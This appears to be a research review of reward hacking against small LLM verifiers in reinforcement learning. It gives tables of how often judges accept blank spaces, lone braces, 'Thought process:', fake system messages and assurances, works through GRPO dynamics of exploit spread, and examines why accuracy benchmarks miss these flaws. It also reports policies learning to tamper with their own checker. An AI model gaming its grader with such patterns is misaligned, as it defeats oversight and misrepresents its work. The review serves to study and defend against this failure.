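The policy did not find the types that work best in this test. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted assurances and fake system messages more often than symbols, and it accepted three times as many assurances as random strings. The policy probably missed them because it can only learn from what it writes. A model solving math problems has little reason to write a fake system message in its answer box. But it writes braces constantly, because mathematical typesetting uses many of them, and a small mistake can leave a brace by itself.

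The test may be somewhat easier for xVerify than for the others, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Several types of output imitate a verdict, using the phrase that introduces general-verifier's verdicts. xVerify's verdicts have a different form, so imitations tailored to it might work better. But R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B's verdicts also differ in form from general-verifier's, and it accepted 16.1% of the plain imitations, compared with 3.6% for general-verifier. xVerify also rejected nearly all of the symbols and random strings, which don't imitate anything.

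### Blank spaces and opening phrases

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from the collapsed run in which the judge was an untuned 72-billion-parameter model and the policy answered almost every question with "Thought Process:". To find out how common the weakness is, they chose ten short responses that contain no answer. Four are single characters: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that might open a solution. They are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

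They submitted each of these as the complete response to about 18,000 questions from five test sets, so every acceptance is a false positive. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain math problems, from grade-school arithmetic to competition level. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover a wide range of other subjects.

The researchers tested three fine-tuned verifiers: general-verifier, the Multi-sub RM, and Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge is an 8-billion-parameter model for olympiad math, built on Llama 3. It writes a short report that extracts the student's answer, gives a verdict, and then justifies the verdict. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each verifier accepted a response. "Worst" is the verifier's highest acceptance rate among the ten responses on that test set.

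| Test set | general-verifier, blank space | general-verifier, "Thought process:" | general-verifier, average of ten | Omni-Judge, worst | Omni-Judge, average of ten | Multi-sub RM, worst | Multi-sub RM, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 26.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 54.1 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| NaturalReasoning | 28.6 | 26.7 | 6.1 | 37.6 | 16.1 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 53.4 | 37.9 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
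| MATH | 66.8 | 55.2 | 13.8 | 49.4 | 23.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 50.5 | 87.0 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **All five** | **45.2** | **44.8** | **9.7** | **54.1** | **14.3** | **11.5** | **1.1** |

General-verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to two-thirds of the MATH problems and "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of the AIME problems. Its overall average acceptance rate is only 9.7%, because it accepted the other eight responses about 1% of the time on average.

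Omni-Judge's errors are spread more evenly. It wrongly accepts six of the ten responses on more than a tenth of the questions each, so its average of 14.3% is higher than general-verifier's, although its worst single result is lower. The Multi-sub RM does much better than both, and nearly all of its errors are on NaturalReasoning, whose questions have open-ended answers.

The results for general-verifier partly fit the behavior that Li and colleagues saw in training. A blank space leaves a gap for the verifier to fill, and "Thought process:" introduces reasoning that never follows. But "Let's solve this problem step by step." also introduces missing reasoning, and general-verifier accepted it on at most 4% of the questions in any test set, so being unfinished is not enough by itself to get a response accepted.

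Li and colleagues tested the same ten responses and got a very different result. In their tests, general-verifier almost never accepted any of them. It accepted at least one of the ten on no more than 0.02% of the problems in any of their four test sets, which included MATH and AIME.

The results probably conflict because the two groups looked for the verdict in different places. Li and colleagues took it from the verifier's first token, when general-verifier has only begun its reasoning. Results for the other verifiers support this explanation. The Multi-sub RM gives its verdict immediately, and its results on MATH are similar in both papers: at least one of the ten responses fooled it on 0.55% of problems in Li and colleagues' test, while the most successful single response fooled it on 0.3% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Omni-Judge normally writes some text before its verdict, and its results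 differ widely, with a maximum of 0.34% in one paper and 54.1% in the other. Zhao and colleagues' figures are the better guide for general-verifier and Omni-Judge, because a training run would also use the verdict at the end of the text.

A smaller test by Li and colleagues also contradicts their low figure. They wrote ten fake answers that imitate the layout of general-verifier's prompt, as if the question had ended and a new, correct answer followed. The verifier accepted at least one of these on 32 of 100 MATH problems, but on only one of 100 GSM8K problems.

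### Why average rates mislead

An average over many patterns would describe the danger well if a policy picked its outputs at random from the researchers' list. In training, a policy that finds a successful pattern produces it more and more often and has no reason to keep using the others. Let $a_k$ be the share of problems on which the verifier accepts pattern *k*, and let *K* be the number of patterns in the test. The published averages are

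$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

but a policy that settles on one pattern can earn up to

$$a_{\max} = \max_k a_k$$

On the AIME problems, general-verifier wrongly accepts the patterns Zhao and colleagues tested 14.7% of the time on average, and it accepts the most successful one, "Thought process:", 87.0% of the time. The policies in Huang and colleagues' runs solved less than a quarter of the AIME 2024 problems. A policy with that success rate would get several times as much reward by answering every AIME problem with "Thought process:" as by trying to solve them. If Zhao and colleagues had tested ten more patterns, none of which worked, general-verifier's average would have halved, but the incentive to cheat would be the same.

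General-verifier looks safer than Omni-Judge on average but more dangerous on its worst pattern, at least on math. The worst pattern matters more when choosing between them, because one effective pattern is enough for reinforcement learning to exploit a verifier.

The acceptance rate for a whole type of fake answer can also hide a successful exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted single symbols on 29.5% of problems, a figure that pools braces with commas, hyphens and other marks. Yet when a policy training with this verifier on DeepScaleR began to use such answers, its training reward surged. At about the same step in another run on those problems, a policy training with xVerify-3B earned an average reward between 0.52 and 0.56. If the first policy was earning about as much, switching entirely to answers accepted 29.5% of the time would have lowered its reward. In that case, either the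 outputs it chose were accepted far more often than average for their type, or it used them mainly on problems it couldn't solve.

Some tests exaggerate the danger instead. For their main results, Li and colleagues counted a problem as vulnerable if any one of several hundred strings fooled the verifier. By this measure, a large untuned Llama model was vulnerable on 99.85% of MATH problems when tested with 936 strings, but the most effective single string fooled it on only 32.7%. To reach the higher figure, a policy would have to learn which string works on which problem.

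A policy can also exploit a pattern only if it can produce it. Li and colleagues attached about 830 different strings to wrong solutions, and on 58.1% of problems at least one string made Omni-Judge accept the solution. The strings that work on Omni-Judge mostly imitate the hidden markers that chat software places between speakers' turns. When the researchers trained their 0.5-billion-parameter policy against Omni-Judge, it never wrote such markers, and the run did not collapse. How much a policy can exploit a verifier therefore depends on the most effective pattern it can produce, and a stronger or differently trained policy might produce more patterns.

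Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the 58 studies they review that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Their clearest evidence is an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately added errors to a rule-based verifier for arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the verifier accepted a pattern only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Hand-written rules can also contain such errors by accident. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a program that accepts the first number in a response.

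Even the maximum is a lower bound on the reward a policy could earn by cheating, because no list contains every pattern. For example, neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues list the truncated solutions that fooled general-verifier in all five of Li and colleagues' runs.

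## How quickly do exploits emerge, and why do they take over?

In the runs against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and VerifyRM-1.5B, hacking became visible after the policy had written roughly one to four million responses. Until then, the training curves looked healthy. GRPO can explain both the long delay and the sudden takeover, because the policy has to write an exploit by chance before the algorithm can reward it, but then receives a large reward for repeating it.

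### The onsets on one scale

Responses are a better unit than training steps for measuring how quickly exploits emerge, because the amount of data per step varies between projects. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step. Hong and colleagues report a batch size of 512 with 16 responses per problem, which is also 8,192 responses per step if the batch size counts problems.

| Verifier | Training problems | Onset (step) | Responses by then |
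|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | DeepScaleR | about 450 | 3.7 million |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Skywork-OR1 | 400 | 3.3 million |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | WebInstruct-Verified | about 200 | 1.6 million |
| VerifyRM-1.5B | DeepMath | about 120 | 1.0 million |

The last figure is the least certain because it depends on whether Hong and colleagues' batch size counts problems or responses. If it counts responses, each step covered only 32 problems, and the collapse came after about 61,000 responses. That reading seems unlikely because the policy would have seen fewer than half of the 10,000 problems by step 120, yet it had already reached about 58% on MATH500, matching the best score of the policy trained with rules. If the batch size counts problems, each step covered 512, ten passes over the data take about 195 steps, and the collapse falls in the second half of the run.

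VerifyRM's runs differ from the others in too many ways for the table to show that it is the easiest verifier to exploit. VerifyRM graded every response alone, while the other runs used Math-Verify for the first check. It also read whole responses, so an exploit could appear anywhere in the text. The policies trained against it were much smaller, had already learned to follow instructions, and trained with a KL penalty. Only Huang and colleagues' three runs share the same policy, verifier and settings. In those runs, the policy found an exploit about twice as fast on science questions as on math. One plausible reason is that Math-Verify rejects most correct science answers, which leaves more decisions to the trained verifier.

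Both groups also notice hacking late. Huang and colleagues estimate each oracle reward from 1,000 answers, so chance could hide a gap of up to about 0.03, or about 250 exploits among the 8,192 responses in each step. The true onset could also fall anywhere between two checkpoints. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict hacking before a run starts, uses an even higher threshold, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. By that definition, the run on WebInstruct-Verified, with its gap of about 0.2, may never have reached onset.

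Much smaller runs can go wrong in a similar number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in Li, Wu and Liu's ten-seed experiment, the empty outputs took hold within about 170 steps. If those runs sampled 16 responses per step, as the same researchers' runs against general-verifier did, this took fewer than 3,000 responses. An empty output is probably easier to produce by chance than a lone brace. But the comparison suggests that the number of updates matters as well as the number of samples, since each update can change the policy only by a limited amount.

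### What an accepted exploit earns

Suppose the policy fails a problem eight times and the verifier accepts one of the failures, a response that is just a brace. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The brace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven responses get −0.38 each. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The update makes all seven less likely, including any careful attempts with one slip in the algebra.

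More generally, if the verifier accepts a share *p* of the group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1−p)), and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

As braces spread through a group of eight responses, each one gets a smaller advantage, but their combined advantage can be larger. A lone brace gets +2.65, while four braces get +1 each, for a total of 4. When seven of the eight responses are braces, the remaining honest failure gets −2.65.

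When all eight responses to a problem are braces, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects the update. Replacing one brace with a correct solution doesn't change this if the verifier accepts the solution, because all eight rewards are still equal. If the verifier rejects the solution because of its notation, the solution's advantage is −2.65. So once a policy has switched to braces, the reward doesn't push it back toward correct solutions. A KL penalty would still pull it toward the starting model, but Huang and colleagues set theirs to zero.

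VerifyRM gives scores between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen responses score 0.98 and one scores 0.99. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is tiny here, so the difference of 0.01 becomes an advantage of +3.87. The algorithm therefore keeps pushing the policy toward whatever scores slightly higher, even if all sixteen answers are wrong. This may be why accuracy fell so far in Hong and colleagues' run. MATH500 accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% in the initial collapse, when the reward was already near its maximum, and ended at 29.7%.

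### When an exploit spreads

Under simplifying assumptions, the GRPO formula implies that an exploit becomes more likely on a problem when *a*, the probability that the verifier accepts it there, is greater than *V*, the mean reward of the policy's responses to that problem. In a large group, the exploit's expected advantage is (*a* − *V*) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the derivation assumes that an output becomes more likely when its expected advantage is positive. Nobody has tested this condition on a small trained verifier.

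The mean reward itself depends on how common the exploit is. If the exploit makes up a share *s* of the responses, and honest attempts earn the reward with probability *c*, then

$$V = sa + (1-s)c, \qquad a - V = (1-s)(a-c)$$

The exploit therefore spreads when the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's honest attempts (*a* > *c*), however rare or common the exploit already is.

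R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted single symbols 29.5% of the time. If each symbol has that chance of being accepted, independently of the others, submitting one gives the policy an advantage only on problems where its honest attempts succeed less than 29.5% of the time. The table shows the calculation for a group of eight with one symbol and seven honest attempts.

| Correct among the other seven | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Expected advantage |
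|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | 0 | +0.78 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 | +0.24 |
| 2 | +1.29 | −0.58 | −0.03 |
| 4 | +0.77 | −1.00 | −0.48 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | −1.87 |

On a problem that the policy never solves, the symbol can be rewarded but not penalized. If the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy doesn't update. If the verifier accepts it, the symbol gets the largest possible advantage. An exploit can therefore take hold on the hardest problems while the policy is still improving on the rest. Rejecting correct answers also helps the exploit. If the policy solves a problem 40% of the time but the verifier misses a third of the correct answers, genuine attempts get an average reward of only about 0.27, so an accepted symbol is reinforced there as well.

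The verifier might always accept the symbol on 29.5% of problems and never on the rest, rather than having a 29.5% chance of accepting it on each attempt. Outputting the symbol would then earn more reward on average than the policy's usual answers on every problem in the first set that the policy doesn't already always solve. The truth is probably between these extremes. Huang and colleagues sampled the verifier's text with some randomness in their tests, so the same answer could pass once and fail the next time.

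The same assumptions can explain why the exploit stays rare for a long time and then spreads quickly. While the exploit earns reward, its odds relative to honest attempts grow by a roughly constant factor per step. Suppose it starts at one response in 100,000, or about one every twelve steps in these runs. Its odds must grow a thousandfold to reach 1% of responses, but only about a hundredfold more to reach half. At a constant rate of growth, the exploit would spend 60% of the time it takes to reach half of responses below 1%, where it hardly affects the reward curve.

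### One output for every problem

A policy uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one problem changes its behavior on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a task small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's false-positive rate constant.

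Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers to an average problem was on the wrong answer. Training cut this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the share ended at 16%, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The increase from 13% to 16% was not reliable at this learning rate, since most of the ten seeds ended near or below their starting point. The contrast was much stronger with GRPO, where the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points when no problems shared a wrong answer and rose by 66 when all of them did. It began to rise instead of fall when a little over a quarter of the problems shared the answer.

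The researchers then gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, and the dependence on sharing disappeared. In the ordinary model, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, while rejecting it makes it less likely. In the simplest version of their theory, the answer becomes more common when the fraction of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's mean reward. This condition has the same form as the one in the previous section but applies to the whole training set. The threshold rises as the policy improves, so an exploit can spread early in training and decline later.

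A brace can take over from correct answers that earn the same reward partly because it is the same output on every problem. Rewards from hundreds of problems therefore reinforce one habit, while correct answers differ from problem to problem. When all problems shared a wrong answer, the updates favoring it on different problems pointed in noticeably similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. The contrast is probably weaker in a large language model, which uses some of the same reasoning skills on different problems.

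The threshold applies to a weighted acceptance rate, in which each problem counts in proportion to how likely the policy is to write the exploit there. In one of Li, Pandey and Chen's settings, a wrong answer was accepted on a quarter of the problems, but the model already wrote it mainly on those, so the weighted share was 68%. The same weighting could explain why braces didn't die out on DeepScaleR, where their unweighted rate of 29.5% is well below the average reward of about one half. If a policy learns to write braces mostly where they work, the problems that reject them do little to discourage their use.

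Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition. Let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For an idealized form of training with very small steps, they prove that *q* grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Here *H* stands for exploits (wrong but accepted responses), *G* for correct responses and *N* for rejected ones. Each vector *s̄* is the direction of weight change that raises the log-probability of its class fastest. The first term is positive if moving from rejected toward correct responses also favors exploits over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so the more of the accepted responses exploits make up, the more the update can favor them.

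In a simulated decision task, how accuracy changed depended on the starting value of *q*. Accuracy improved when *q* started at 0.1 and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5. At 0.3, accuracy rose and then fell, as it did in the runs against small verifiers. Moya and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs, but only 2.2% of the outputs were correct. This is strong evidence about how an exploit spreads, but it doesn't show how a model discovers one, because every prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits and the researchers had already trained the model on examples of copying it.

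### How much the starting frequency matters

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) varied how easy an exploit was to find. They changed an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers to accept any response containing a chosen three-word phrase, with a separate training run for each phrase. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote the phrase. They also computed the phrase's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing it would earn from a perfect verifier. A positive value means the phrase tends to accompany correct answers. With the unmodified checker, the policy's reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

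| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases are about equally associated with wrong answers, but the policy initially wrote one of them twice as often as the other. The run with the more common phrase collapsed into repeating the prompt. In the other run, the phrase disappeared and the policy learned arithmetic normally. The two phrases associated with correct answers both led to a plateau. Gupta and Joshi summarize these results as damage that follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. The original paper gives no such formula, and the examples don't fit one well. "Add the first" did far more damage than "let me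 verify", although its product of advantage and frequency is positive and only slightly larger in magnitude.

"Let me verify" also doesn't fit the simple condition for spread. The checker accepted the phrase every time, so by that condition it should have spread. Correct answers seem to have displaced it because they earned the same reward and were more common from the start. The condition describes the pressure on an exploit at one moment, and other changes in the policy can outweigh that pressure.

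Other runs fit the condition better. In the collapse caused by the word "python", the policy wrote imitation code and invented its output. When Egashira and colleagues lowered the acceptance rate to 80%, one policy started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the exploit never took hold. Training stops favoring a less reliable exploit once honest attempts succeed more often than it does. A policy that never wrote "python" trained normally.

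The pattern in the table suggests that braces should have faded on DeepScaleR, since they are always wrong and were presumably very rare at the start, whereas even the "rare" phrases appeared in 5% of responses. Two differences may explain why they didn't. The DeepScaleR run covered 3.7 million responses, while the phrase runs lasted at most 300 steps of 256 responses, or about 77,000. The DeepScaleR policy also still failed on many problems, while the arithmetic policy came to solve nearly all of them. A rare exploit therefore had more time on DeepScaleR and more problems on which it could increase the reward.

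Chance also affects whether and when a policy finds an exploit. Compared with the fine-tuned version of Huang and colleagues' verifier, the untuned version accepted single symbols nearly as often (23.6% of the time) and random text about twice as often, yet their policy never exploited it. The policy may not have found a reliable exploit in time. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that it was not strong enough, but the same starting model did exploit the fine-tuned verifier. *SimHack* also notes that onset times vary between repeated runs with identical settings.

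Earlier training can also make an exploit more likely to emerge. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test of reward hacking in which a policy can tamper with its own checker, only two of eight standard models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Two models that had first trained on data containing examples of cheating, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, started with cheating rates near zero but learned the exploit within 100 steps and ended above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after the same earlier training.

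### Does training create exploits or select existing errors?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly selects errors that the starting model already makes. The best evidence is in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small models to write Python programs, rewarding one group using the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and ran five seeds of 400 steps for each group.

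Programs that passed the weak original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang audited all of them and found that about half were wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as defective extra tests. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in this share either, although a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in one of them. Policies trained with the weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward but did about as well on new problems. Zhang also sampled the untrained models and kept only the programs that passed the weak tests and failed the extra ones. These programs already produced the characteristic wrong outputs, in nine of eleven cases at least as often as after training. Training changed how often these outputs appeared among all accepted programs, but not what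 was wrong with them.

There is a theoretical argument for this view too. If a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting model and training reaches the exact optimum, the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward keep their original odds. If 1% of a model's accepted responses to a problem are exploits before training, 1% will be afterwards.

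Selection alone can still fill the output with braces on problems that the starting model rarely solves. Suppose that the model solves a hard problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts and, in 1 of 1,000, writes a brace that the verifier accepts. Braces then make up 91% of its accepted responses. Training that only selects among responses the model already produces would preserve that share while making accepted responses far more common.

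Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the two accounts apply to different kinds of error. The wrong programs in Zhang's study are specific to one task and look like honest attempts. On the task where they were most common, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs, so there was no single habit to reinforce. The exploit in *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, works on every problem. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely the exploits in either study work.

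Small trained verifiers can wrongly accept both near misses and answers unrelated to the problem. Zhang's results suggest that accepting a near miss, such as a wrong unit on a particular physics question, will inflate the reward by a steady amount. A brace or a string of random characters can be submitted for any problem, so a model that learns to output one can earn rewards across much of the training set. Steady selection alone does not easily explain the sudden surge in Huang and colleagues' runs, hundreds of steps into training.

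## Why did good accuracy scores fail to predict the exploits?

Developers usually test a verifier before they train a policy against it. They collect answers to a set of problems, label each answer correct or wrong, and count how often the verifier agrees with the labels. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and VerifyRM-1.5B did well on these static tests, but policies then exploited both. The test answers were models' genuine attempts at the problems, so the tests could not measure how the verifiers would treat an answer consisting only of a single brace.

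### Scores before the collapse

Huang and colleagues tested their verifiers on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, because a hybrid verifier passes only those to the model. Averaged over four math datasets, fine-tuning raised precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. On DeepScaleR, recall rose only from 0.50 to 0.58, and precision fell from 0.70 to 0.69. For every 100 correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, the untuned model accepted about 21 wrong answers and the fine-tuned one about 26. Even this comparison is unreliable, because Math-Verify misses only 6.5% of the correct answers on DeepScaleR, so a sample of 1,000 answers would contain at most 65 correct ones that it missed.

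Once combined with Math-Verify, the untuned and fine-tuned models scored almost the same. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid with the untuned model had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.968, and the hybrid with the fine-tuned model had 0.983 and 0.973. Per 1,000 correct answers in the test, the first accepts about 14 wrong answers and the second about 17. Math-Verify accounts for about five of them in each case. The difference of three answers was too small to predict that one training run would collapse and the other would not.

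VerifyRM was exploited even though it scored 89.42% on the math part of VerifyBench, the highest of the eleven verifiers and reward models that Hong and colleagues compared. xVerify-3B scored lower, at 82.23%, but was not exploited during a training run on DeepScaleR. xVerify-0.5B scored 70.68%, well below Math-Verify's 79.93%, yet it accepted only five of Huang and colleagues' 6,123 fake answers.

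Hong and colleagues kept retraining one version of VerifyRM during the run, and the policy trained against it did not collapse. This version's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7%, only 0.3 points above the fixed version, a difference of about three answers on a test of about 1,100. Retraining evidently changed something important that the score did not measure. It may not have made the verifier more robust at any given moment, though, because a policy also has less time to exploit a weakness if the verifier keeps changing.

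Larger judges show the same mismatch. Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on all of VerifyBench and how often the judges accepted their ten responses without an answer, such as a blank space or "Thought process:".

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) | Answerless responses accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.70 | 6.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.00 | 1.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00 | 12.4 |
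| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.30 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.15 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.50 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.05 | 12.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 80.20 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.95 | 76.9 |
| general-verifier | 67.65 | 9.7 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in the run where the policy came to answer almost everything with "Thought Process:". Its accuracy is within a point of that of the Multi-sub RM, which was trained on its verdicts, but it accepts answerless responses about 60 times as often. Across the ten judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of accepting answerless responses is very close to zero. Excluding general-verifier, the outlier in accuracy, the correlation is about −0.3, which is still weak and could easily be chance with nine judges.

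Static scores have some value. In Huang and colleagues' test on answers that the rules had missed, general-verifier (precision 0.90, recall 0.86) and xVerify-3B (0.90 and 0.78) did best, and the policies trained with them showed no hacking. Only the untuned model broke the pattern, since it scored lowest and its policy didn't exploit it either. Without it, accuracy would have looked like a good predictor.

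### What a fixed test set leaves out

Suppose a test set contains 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, all of them genuine attempts. Verifiers A and B each accept 570 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so both have an accuracy of 95.8%, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.95. The only difference is that B accepts a lone brace as an answer on 90% of problems, while A never does. The scores don't reflect this difference because no answer in the test set is a lone brace.

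Suppose we then train a policy that solves half of its problems. At first, either verifier gives it an average reward of 0.49, nearly all of it for correct answers. If the policy learns to write a brace whenever it would otherwise fail, its average reward from A drops slightly, to 0.475, and its average reward from B rises to 0.925. B has not changed, but its precision on these outputs is only 0.51. If the policy writes only braces, its average reward from B is still 0.90, and B's precision is zero.

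The false-positive rate that a test measures is an average over the types of wrong answer in it:

$$F = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

$w_k$ is the share of wrong answers of type *k*, and $a_k$ is the verifier's acceptance rate for that type. A type missing from the test adds nothing to *F*, even if the verifier always accepts it and training later makes it the most common type.

Adding a few braces to the test would not help much if developers looked only at overall accuracy. One brace among 1,000 answers would lower B's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 0.6 points. Developers have to measure the acceptance rate for braces on many problems and report it separately.

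Collecting more ordinary answers is also inefficient. If a policy initially leaves a stray brace in the answer box once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 8,000 has about an 8% chance of containing one. The DeepScaleR run covered about 3.7 million responses before the rewards diverged. At that rate, about 37 of them would contain a stray brace even if training had never made it more common. Huang and colleagues also took their test answers from models other than the policy, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. Such models probably make this mistake less often than an untrained base model.

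The verifier's fine-tuning data had the same gap. The DeepScaleR part of the test used different problems from the fine-tuning data, but in both, the same strong model wrote the answers and GPT-4o labeled them. A high score therefore showed that the verifier had learned to compare one strong model's answers with the references, but it had not been trained or tested on rejecting text that wasn't an answer.

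### Did fine-tuning make the verifier more fragile?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning made their verifier easier to fool. Its average acceptance rate across their 13 types of fake answer rose from 12.3% to 18.8%, but the rate did not change in the same way for every type.

| Type of fake answer | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt mimicry | 1.7 | 32.5 |
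| Instruction hijacking | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| Adversarial prefixes | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| Empty symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Answer repetition | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 |

Fake system messages alone account for more than a third of the total increase. Together with orders to accept the answer, an AI's assurances, imitation verdicts and text in look-alike characters, they account for 93%. But the policy mainly used single symbols and random text. Acceptance of symbols rose by 5.9 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, while acceptance of random text fell by half. Average acceptance of the two fell slightly, from 22.2% to 20.1%.

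The test supports the claim that fine-tuning made the verifier more fragile in general, but it does not explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. The difference between the two versions may be larger for the brace than for symbols overall, and separate acceptance rates for each symbol would show whether it is.

Fine-tuning may also have made the verifier more likely to accept any kind of answer. Without Math-Verify, its recall on DeepScaleR rose from 0.774 to 0.892, while its precision barely changed. A verifier that accepts correct answers more often may also accept a fake system message more often. This would fit most of the results in the table, but not the one for random text.

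#### The two prompts

The prompts also complicate this comparison, because only the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question and only the untuned verifier's prompt told it to reject nonsense. If the researchers kept these prompts when they tested the fake answers, the differences in the table above could come from the prompts as well as the models.

The prompts probably differed in the training runs as well, although Huang and colleagues specify the untuned verifier's prompt only for evaluation.

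Leaving the question out of the prompt can greatly change how often a model accepts responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct two nearly identical prompts, one with the question and one without. The table shows how often each model accepted the ten answerless responses on average.

| Test set | 7B, with question (%) | 7B, without (%) | 72B, with question (%) | 72B, without (%) |
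|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 6.1 | 78.7 | 2.8 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0 | 0.2 | 51.4 | 4.9 |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 2.3 | 62.3 | 50.1 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own result instead of with the response. They can't do this if they aren't given the question. The same mistake could explain how R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B turned a lone brace into {0.3}.

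Leaving out the question protects the verifier less than the averages suggest. On MATH, it cut the 7B model's acceptance rate from 23.8% to 0.5% for a blank space, but only from 31.0% to 22.2% for the word "Solution". A policy that found "Solution" could still exploit the verifier. Omitting the question also has a drawback outside math, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

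The effect on MATH is larger than the 6.5-point rise that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning, so the prompt could plausibly account for all of it. But Zhao and colleagues tested general models that answered yes or no immediately, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons first may respond differently. Including the question in the prompt is also not enough to make a verifier exploitable in training, since Huang and colleagues also included it for xVerify-3B and general-verifier, and neither run showed hacking.

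The instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings probably mattered less, because the untuned model accepted random strings about twice as often as the fine-tuned one. Either the instruction did little, or the researchers didn't use it in this test. Testing both models with both prompts on the same 6,123 fake answers would separate the effects of fine-tuning and the prompt without any reinforcement learning.

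### One verifier, several accuracies
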